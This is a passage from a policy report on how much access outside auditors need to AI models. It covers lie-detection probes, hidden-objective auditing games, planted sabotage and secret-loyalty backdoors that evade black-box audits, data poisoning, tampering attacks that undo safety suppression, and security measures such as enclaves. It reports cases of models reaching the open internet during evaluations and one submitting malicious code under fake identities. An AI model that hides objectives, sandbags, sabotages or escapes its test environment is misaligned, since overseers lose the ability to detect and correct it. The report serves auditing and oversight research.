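An auditor without access to hidden layers scores 0.90 with thirty times as many transcripts, almost matching the 0.92 of an auditor who can see one layer. A developer could reasonably propose that the auditor use more transcripts instead of seeing a layer. The auditor could collect them by querying the model and telling it when to lie. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

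How much deeper access helps varies between models. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 to the Mistral score but only 0.08 to the Gemma score. Mistral's was also the only model on which more data could make up for lack of access to the hidden layers. An agreement that sets access based on what worked for one model could therefore give the auditor too little access to another.

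Goyal and colleagues then tried the trained probes on other kinds of lie. In some, a model denies knowing an answer or picks a different one because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In others, the model claims the opposite of what it has said about itself. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. When models chose a different answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

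Wider access sometimes made these results worse. On lies of that last kind, the score peaked when the probe had access to token probabilities and fell modestly as hidden layers were added. With access to hidden layers, more data also tended to lower scores on new kinds of lie. A plausible reason is that hidden layers contain much detail specific to the lies in the training set, and the probe learns that detail instead of something common to all lies. The rise from 0.90 to 0.92 therefore applies only when an auditor has good examples of the lies it is looking for, and auditors rarely know in advance how a model will lie.

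The experiments have other limits. Two of the three tasks use very small classifiers, and the third uses open models on benchmark questions. In the first two tasks, the probe learned from more than 1,000 other models whose defects were known, which an auditor of a leading language model would not have. Goyal and colleagues tested access only as deep as activations, so they did not measure what an auditor gains by altering the weights, keeping a copy of them or reading the training data.

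### The hidden-objective game

Evidence on weights and training data comes mainly from auditing games like the one on sandbagging. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a game in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal it. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues report that the team limited to an API failed, whereas access to the weights and training data led to success.

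Four teams are too few to prove much about deep access, though people often cite this result as evidence for it. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the API team. With only one API team, researchers would need 19 others, all successful, to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Three teams with each kind of access would also be enough if every API team failed and every other team succeeded. The teams may also have differed in skill, and because the weights and the training data were provided together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

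AI agents can attempt the same game repeatedly because they start afresh each time, whereas human teams can't replay it once they know the answer. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, tools for reading the model's internals and a search tool for its training data solved the game in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. When Anthropic used more computing power to run many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent with no change in access.

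Anthropic found that the internals tools and the training-data search were key to its agent winning the game. This is stronger evidence for deep access than the four teams' results, but Anthropic developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, and the agent sometimes failed in ways a person would not.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, with one extra tool at a time, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses at the behaviour was right.

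With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The three best tools all relied on queries:

| Query tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

In each case, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the tool. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the auditor gained most from a better supply of prompts. It also needed more control over the input than a developer's chat interface may allow, though this requires less access than examining the model's internals.

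Tools that read or changed activations gave mixed results. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. One tool adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations as it writes, but this often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

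In one case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, which pointed to AI governance, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16. However, two of the query tools led to success in 15 of 16.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an improved honesty tool that found 83 to 91 percent of the behaviours in models trained on documents, compared with 35 to 39 percent for the original. That is about the same as the best query tool, which had already found 83 to 87 percent in those models.

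*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to train models to report the behaviours they have learned. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59 percent of attempts across all the training methods, compared with 53 percent for the best query tool in the same comparison and 44 percent for the best earlier internals tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for their best query tool, so the lead over queries is between 1 and 6 points.

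These figures are weak evidence about false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and a company would not accept an audit that offered ten guesses. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor examines medical prediction models, some sound and some with planted flaws, through queries alone. It also examines two models with their weights loaded. Both are sound, so the comparison can show whether access to weights leads to more or fewer false alarms, but not whether it helps an auditor find a flaw.

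Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may make a model easier to audit. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, and they expect more capable agents to need less help using their tools.

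### Overt sabotage and secret loyalty

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that concealment matters more than the seriousness of a defect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly.

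The automated tester alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but that evidence did not show up in the averages and summaries. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, and reading more of them would have helped more than wider access.

The auditor had an insider's advantage. The models sabotaged Anthropic's own work far more than other work, and the auditor used Anthropic's internal set-up to create suitable tasks. An outside auditor who could query the models in the same way but didn't know how the company uses them might have sent the wrong queries.

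Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a behaviour that was harder to find. They trained models to encourage extreme acts benefiting a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met this condition, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

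Knowing the politician's name helped the auditor more than changing the query technique. Without the name, the auditor found nothing in 30 attempts with each of five techniques, even when the auditor knew which kind of user would set off the behaviour. Once the auditor had the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one of the models.

An auditor could in principle test every combination of politician and condition, comparing the results with those for similar candidates. With 100 politicians and 100 conditions there are 10,000 combinations, so running 20 test conversations for each would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad set of suspects.

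The behaviour took much less work to find in the training data. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how worrying they were. When 12.5 percent of the set was poisoned, 7 conversations received the highest rating, and 5 of them were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, 3 conversations received the highest rating and 1 was poisoned, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

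This worked because a fairly large share of the data was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor during a model's initial training. A random sample of 100 from a dataset of many millions would almost certainly contain none of them, so the auditor would have to search the whole dataset. An attacker might also write examples that look harmless. Lamerton and Roger found that access to training data helped more than queries did, but they did not compare it with tools that read the model's activations.

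### Tests that alter the model

An auditor can also test a model by tampering with it, which means altering its weights or activations. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared tampering with attacks that use only prompts. They used eight methods to suppress Llama 3 8B's knowledge of hazardous biology, which produced 64 versions of the model, and added one version that other researchers had released. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

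The original model answered 70 percent of a set of biology questions correctly. After the most successful suppression method, it answered 26 percent correctly, about the rate of guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28 percent, so an auditor who could only query the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66 percent.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Some of the prompt attacks used gradients, so an auditor who could only query the model might have done even worse. AISI also contributed a prompt attack whose details it withheld from outside researchers. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 versions.

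The brief fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates. Only one suppression method largely resisted it, and that method produced models that wrote poorly.

The meaning of such a score depends on who can alter the model. If the weights are public, or customers can fine-tune the model, the score measures something an attacker could do. If users can only send prompts, the score probably overstates what they could get out of the model, but it is still useful as a cautious estimate because nobody can test prompts that attackers have yet to invent. Che and colleagues also predicted the worst prompt attack somewhat better when they included tampering results, with the correlation between prediction and outcome rising from 0.77 to 0.83. These results come from variants of one small model, though a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests gave similar results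 for fine-tuning.

A tampering test can also mislead if the model loses its general ability, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer write sensibly poses little danger. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit, therefore measures both how useful and how harmful a model is after tampering, and applies the same tests to many attacks and defences.

Fine-tuning is better at revealing what a model can do than whether it was hiding something. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full performance of every sandbagging model, but sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. An auditor can therefore use the higher score to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, but can't conclude from the rise alone that the model was underperforming on purpose.

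Activations partly helped with that second question. In one sandbagging model, a probe correctly indicated deception across many tasks and was much more effective than reading transcripts had been. However, harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered the probe.

Two newer methods use deeper access to look for behaviours whose trigger the auditor doesn't know:

- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring a hidden behaviour to the surface. The examples need not closely resemble the behaviour. The method still needs a comparison with other ways of auditing.
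- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that reads activations without having the model write anything. It requires a clean reference model to compare with the suspect one. An outside auditor would usually have to get this from the developer, and would miss a behaviour that the reference model shared.

The developer could run the fine-tuning or record the activations on its own servers, so the auditor would not need a copy of the weights for either method.

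### Which access answers which question

An auditor may also have to explain why something went wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have poisoned the model's training data, planted a false document in the files it consults, or given it a hostile instruction. A regulator who sees only the outputs can't easily tell these causes apart, because each could produce the same advice.

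More queries would give the regulator more examples of bad advice but would rarely reveal the cause. The firm's logs would show which documents and instructions the assistant had received, and the firm could replay the events using the parts of the system it controls. Only the model's provider could compare the weights before and after an update, or trace the behaviour to particular training examples.

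| Question | What more queries can do | What deeper access can add |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups? | Usually answer it | Internals can reveal bias that the chosen queries miss |
| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | Come close on some models | One hidden layer brings most of the improvement |
| Did the developer swap the model's answers? | Nothing, without another account to compare | Internals help; running the actual weights avoids the problem |
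| What is the most the model can do? | Set a minimum | Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate |
| Does the model have a secret loyalty or backdoor? | Help if the auditor knows what to look for | Training data can expose it; internals may |
| What was in the training data? | Give indirect evidence | The data itself answers it |
| What caused an incident? | Suggest explanations | Logs identify causes in use; weights and training data identify causes in training |

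For the questions at the top of the table, a developer that wants to keep its model closed can fairly offer more queries, transcripts or computing power. For the questions at the bottom, the auditor should turn down such an offer, because more queries would make the audit more expensive without making its answer much more certain.

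## Security risks at each stage and how to reduce them

Security is a developer's main reason to refuse when an auditor asks for the weights or training data rather than more queries. Hurel and colleagues tried to identify the dangers that each kind of access creates. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from leading AI developers, evaluation organisations and cybersecurity. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project.

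Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and risk in a matrix. The ratings, which they call indicative, are expert judgements informed by published research and reported incidents. They apply to closed models and private evaluators, not to regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

### How RUSI rates the risks

Two of the seven risk categories could give a rival a copy of the model or something close to it. Model theft means taking the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.

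Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor, while a safety bypass avoids its safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. Credential compromise means an outsider obtains an evaluator's login, and access persistence means the login still works after the audit ends. The matrix's eighth column covers weaponisation, the real-world harm that may follow, such as an automated cyberattack.

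| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Med | Low | – | High | Med | Low | Med | Med |
| Internals, reading | High | Med | – | Med | Med | High | Med | – |
| Internals, changing | Med | – | High | High | High | Med | Med | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Med | – | Med | Med | Med |
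| Training data | – | High | Med | Low | Med | High | Med | – |
| Internal test results | – | Med | Low | Med | Low | High | Med | – |
| Tools and test environment | – | – | – | Med | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Med | Low | Med | Low | Med | Med | High | High |

A dash means the combination does not apply. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and "Low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely the harm is or how much damage it would do, so adding them up would be meaningless. Queries get a High for safety bypass because people jailbreak models by querying them, but any customer can do that, so this rating doesn't show how much risk an auditor adds, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to admit one.

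The rows also don't match the stages of an audit exactly. Token probabilities belong to the first row. The second row covers everything from a few activations to the full weights, so it can't show how much riskier weight access is than internals access. Hurel and colleagues borrow the labels AL1 to AL3 from the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues but put raw chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1.

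### What can leak through queries alone

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can also use it with only customer accounts. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese AI companies had over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six such companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. Even the shallowest stage of an audit therefore allows some copying, which is one reason risk does not simply rise with depth of access.

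An honest auditor adds little to this risk. An audit of 30,000 queries would amount to about 0.2 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. But the risk grows if the auditor can query things that customers can't, such as raw chain of thought or a helpful-only model. Distillers particularly want the reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who extracted protected reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the company's models, without breaking into a database. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. A developer that offers both so that it can keep its weights closed avoids the risk of sharing the weights but takes on these risks instead.

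Query access to an unreleased model is also a target for theft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced a limited release for testing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they got in through a contractor's environment by guessing the model's web address. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, but the intruders could query a model that the company considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks.

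Defences against distillation are improving, but they can distort an audit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. An auditor who sends thousands of systematic queries from a new account could look like a distiller, and might end up testing answers that no ordinary customer receives. The developer can exempt the audit account, but if the auditor also tests through a customer's account for comparison, as in the hospital example, the defence could produce a difference between the two that has nothing to do with the model.

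The matrix leaves out harm from the model's own misbehaviour because Hurel and colleagues limit their analysis to the part people play. Events in 2026 suggest this is a serious gap. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in AISI's evaluation of July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. The danger in these cases came from what the model could reach, so a developer has good reason to check an auditor's test environment even when the auditor will only send queries.

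### From token probabilities to the weights

Researchers have recovered details of a commercial model's architecture, such as the width of its hidden layers, from the token probabilities it returned. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat even light access to internals as a security risk. Such details could help a competitor, but they are far from enough to reproduce the model. Full activations and gradients could reveal more, possibly including some of the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how many layers an auditor sees. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on lies, access to a single hidden layer brought nearly all of the benefit, so an auditor studying that question would lose little under such a limit.

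Access to a model's weights is most dangerous when the auditor holds a copy of them. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA, a leading model still under development, to outside researchers it had approved. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection. This is the closest of their examples to an audit. Most of the others involve criminals, company insiders or ordinary business software.

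Vetting offers limited protection once many people hold a copy of the model's weights. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With three recipients, it is about 3 percent. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, auditors have no copy to leak, although an intruder might still use an auditor's account to attack the servers.

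Permission to change a model's internals gets four High ratings, more than any other kind of access, because it lets someone remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. An auditor who fine-tunes a model to test its limits may do much the same thing for a good reason. Customers are at risk only if the altered version goes into service or leaks, so the developer should make a separate copy for the audit and delete it afterwards. The auditor may still have the examples that undid the safeguards, which would be useful to anyone else who could fine-tune the model.

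### Training data and internal records

Training data has no rating for model theft because a dataset is not a model. It is rated High for capability reconstruction because someone could use the data and the methods for preparing it to build a similar model. Hurel and colleagues illustrate this risk with the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's AI data centres. He was an insider, so the case shows that such secrets are valuable but not that auditors tend to take them.

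Internal records are also easy to expose by accident. A contractor for Anthropic left a folder online that anyone could open, containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. There is no evidence of malicious use. Test results can be more dangerous than that folder, because a transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it. Charnock and colleagues add that transcripts may contain hazardous details, for example about specific pathogens.

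The RUSI categories mainly describe losses to the developer, but dataset access also affects the people whose messages or medical notes are in the dataset. A confidentiality agreement may fully protect the company's secrets if nobody breaks it, but a patient still loses some privacy when a stranger reads their file. Query access carries some of this risk too, since researchers have extracted training text from GPT-2, an early language model, but an auditor with the whole dataset could read far more.

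For many questions, the auditor doesn't need to read much. In the secret-loyalty experiment by Lamerton and Roger, an AI monitor read 100 training conversations and gave only a few of them its highest rating. If a developer ran a similar monitor on its own servers, the auditor could read just the flagged conversations, plus a small random sample to check what the monitor missed.

### Accounts, logs and secure rooms

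**Time-limited accounts** suit every stage. An account that closes automatically removes the risk that an auditor keeps access longer than needed, and a cap on queries slows bulk copying. Apollo Research, for example, had rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Hardware security keys help protect the login while the account is open. These ordinary security measures were mature by 2025. But an auditor whose account has closed can't repeat a test after the company updates the model, and a tight cap makes rare defects harder to find.

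**Logging** also suits every stage and was equally mature. A log of what the auditor opened and ran can help the developer detect a theft and work out who was responsible, though it can't prevent one. It may also show the developer the auditor's questions. The developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and could learn where an auditor who suspects misconduct is looking. The parties could agree to record file access and data volumes but keep the prompt text sealed unless there is a security incident.

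**On-site work** suits access to weights and development records. Gomez and colleagues propose "clean rooms" for technical material, with computers that lack an outside network connection, clipboard, external drives and screen capture. For the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for the weights, the auditor would have to visit a secure room at the developer's headquarters. The developer keeps every file, but people can still remember what they read. The auditor may also be unable to use its own tools or take transcripts away to recheck later.

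In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation for security reasons but thought an international system of such visits was unfeasible because no global authority could require states to accept them. They recommended voluntary visits in the meantime. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both hosted evaluators voluntarily, but the practice was still new.

### Interfaces and secure enclaves

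**A remote interface** runs the auditor's computations on the developer's servers and returns only the results, which Casper and colleagues describe as "de facto white-box" access. It suits both internals access and weight access. Because the results can reveal something about the weights, the developer has to restrict them, and each restriction rules out some tests. For instance, if the interface returns only a classifier's score, the auditor can't search the activations for something unexpected. The auditor also has to trust that the server used the right model.

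Parts of this approach were already mature in 2025. Companies sold fine-tuning as a service, and Tlaie and Farrell pointed to NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, two projects that help researchers study the internals of large models. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried deep access to a closed model.

**A secure enclave** reduces the need to trust the owner of the server. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both parties compare this fingerprint with the one they expect. The developer then loads the weights, the auditor loads the test questions, and both approve the code. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results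 and shuts down, without either party seeing what the other loaded.

Enclave technology advanced quickly. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect an audit's inputs, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. In June of that year, *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presented a prototype that ran typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1. The prototype was also meant to let users verify that the model they were using had passed its audit. By April 2026, Microsoft was selling access to language models running inside enclaves, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats as a sign that the approach is becoming practical.

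*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant test for audits, a November run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 chip. The questions came from a private reserve that no model had processed. AVERI encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute contributed a second set of private questions. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2 and only five rows of test data.

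The new pilot is good evidence that enclaves can protect an auditor's questions, but it provides little evidence about deeper access. The auditors got answers to prompts, as they would have through an API, and the test did not involve gradients, activations or fine-tuning.

AVERI also had to trust Google in several ways. An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude against the user. Here the cloud operator was Google, the company AVERI wanted to hide its questions from, and Google's services also signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users also have to trust the cloud operator to protect the hardware from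 physical attack.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent and identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. This limits auditors, because running new code to follow up a strange result requires another round of approval. Model size is another obstacle, since a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 chips like the one in the pilot just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of chips next.

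### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which hides them but would expose any later change. The developer can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer to a particular input. This would catch the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues studied.

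These proofs suit narrow claims at the query stage, or claims about how a developer trained a model. They don't let an auditor explore, because each proof covers only a statement the parties have already defined. A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is safe. Wang (2026) explicitly says in *NanoZK* that the method can't address data poisoning.

Speed is the main practical problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, takes 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a small model by 2026 standards. At that rate, proving 2,000 answers one after another would take nine days, and 30,000 would take about 135. The paper's own protocol is far faster, and the auditor can check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. But each proof contains some of the model's weights and activations, so the developer gives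 up some secrecy.

The difficulty comes from the number of calculations. A single proof covering even GPT-2 Small, which has about 124 million parameters, would contain more than a billion mathematical constraints. Wang therefore proves each layer separately and links the results.

Proofs of training had reached somewhat larger models by October 2026. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, in a 512-token test that counts only the operations it covers. Committing to the weights took a little over two minutes per billion parameters. If that trend held, a trillion parameters would take about a day and a half. Proofs were therefore still a research tool for leading models. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, was further behind, and Tlaie and Farrell described it in 2025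 as far from ready for modern language models.

### Asking questions of the training data

A developer can answer an auditor's questions about its training data, such as how many documents mention a certain hospital, without handing the data over. This protects the dataset from copying, but the auditor cannot browse it and notice something nobody thought to ask about. Searching a dataset is ordinary database work, but Charnock and colleagues place controlled queries at the most comprehensive of their three levels of disclosure, so an auditor may need a specific reason to get them.

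Answers can still identify people. If an auditor asks how many patients over 90 in one town have a rare disease, the answer may be one. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less an answer can reveal about any one person. If each person contributes at most one document to a count, the developer can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average.

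The noise that differential privacy adds hardly matters in a count of 40,000, and an auditor who knew which phrase to look for would still notice 250 poisoned documents. But the auditor couldn't use noisy counts to check a claim that a model's training data contains no records from a group of hospitals, because zero records would look the same as three. An exact search in a clean room would suit that claim better. Repeated questions also weaken the protection. Fifty questions at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 5, so the developer has to limit how many the auditor asks. The mathematics of differential privacy was well established by 2025, but the method can't give exact answers about individual records while also hiding them.

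### Do these tools make staging unnecessary?

If an auditor can use the weights without being able to take them, a developer has less reason to insist on starting with queries. How much less depends on how much security risk contributes to the drawbacks of deep access. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, giving auditors deep access to every model requires 922 more deep audits than staging and finds 18 more defects, or about 51 additional deep audits per extra defect.

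Suppose security risk makes up 60 percent of the cost of a deep audit and better tools remove nine-tenths of that risk. Finding an extra defect would then cost as much as 24 deep audits did before the tools. If security risk makes up only 20 percent of the cost, finding an extra defect would still cost as much as 42 of those earlier audits. The rest of an audit's cost is fees, time and staff, which the tools may increase.

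The tools also leave some problems of trust. An auditor who uses an enclave relies more on the chip maker and the cloud operator than on the developer, which helps less if the developer is also the cloud operator. The developer must still worry about what leaves the enclave. If an auditor finds 50 examples that undo a model's safeguards, those examples are dangerous even if the auditor worked securely.

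In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies could rely on them at scale. The November pilot partly addresses this concern for queries to one of Google's lighter models, but not for access to the weights of its largest model.

For now, these tools are more useful for opening the later stages of an audit quickly. Before the audit, a developer could set up an enclave or remote interface with access to fine-tuning and activations switched off, and the contract could specify which trigger switches each one on. An auditor who met a trigger could then start the next stage without waiting weeks for new security arrangements. Once this is set up, the developer also has a weaker security argument for refusing deep access from the start when the audit concerns backdoors or other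 defects that queries rarely reveal.

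## What each stage costs, and the OpenAI investigation of 2026

An audit takes money, staff and time even if it puts no secrets at risk. A deeper stage usually costs more than a shallow one, and much of the extra expense falls on the developer, which has to prepare and supervise the access. Starting with queries avoids that expense if the audit ends there, but if the audit goes deeper, the auditor and developer may pay for some of the work twice.

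### Who pays for what

| Stage | Computing | Auditor's work | Developer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Generating answers, often in large numbers | Writing tests, grading answers and checking the grades | Opening an account, raising rate limits, answering questions |
| Internals or weights | Adds fine-tuning or recording activations, usually on the developer's hardware | Adapting tools to an unfamiliar model | Building an interface or a secure room, and supervising its use |
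| Development records | Searching and classifying large files | Learning how the company made and selected the records | Finding the data, explaining it, reviewing what the auditor may publish |

The computing for an audit can be cheap. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an academic audit of apparent self-improvement in language models, cost $3,171 for 48 runs that produced 3.4 million answers. Most of the money paid for generating answers. One of the main audits needed about 600,000 answers and roughly 270 training updates. Fine-tuning adds little to the computing bill at that scale, but the study used a commercial service that already offered it. A developer without such a service would have to build one for the auditor.

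The study also supports starting small. Pilots costing $2 in total exposed four of the seven failure modes it describes, while the three main audits cost $1,465.

Auditing a leading developer can cost over a hundred times as much. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that its work on the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment for its staff's time. This arrangement keeps the developer from controlling the auditor's pay, but few auditors could have bought the credits themselves.

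For a developer, experienced staff may be scarcer than computing power. Charnock and colleagues point out that setting up the safeguards for deeper access takes experienced people, whom a company may not have or may need elsewhere. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation, and following common standards so that the developer and auditor spend less time negotiating.

### How long evaluators get

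Release delay is probably the biggest burden for a leading developer, and it is hard for an outsider to check. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators have often had much less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that AISI received an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch.

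METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks that November. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one company had allowed an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks.

The few figures for 2026 differ sharply between tests of a model and reviews of a company:

| Exercise | Period | Length |
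|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's biological-risk tests of two versions of GPT-5.5 | 2–9 April 2026 | 6 weekdays |
| METR's review of risks from internal AI agents at four companies | 16 February–16 March 2026 | 21 weekdays |
| Transluce's embedded pilot at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Apollo Research's embedded pilot at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | 4 months |

The SecureBio dates are from miclchen's list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR did not spend all 21 weekdays on one model. METR repeated the exercise from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By late 2026, some evaluators had months inside a company, but the one recent pre-release test in the table was still much shorter than the Code's 20 days.

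Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely have time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat a test that failed. Taking longer causes delay, and the developer may also keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version the evaluators tested may differ too much from the one it releases.

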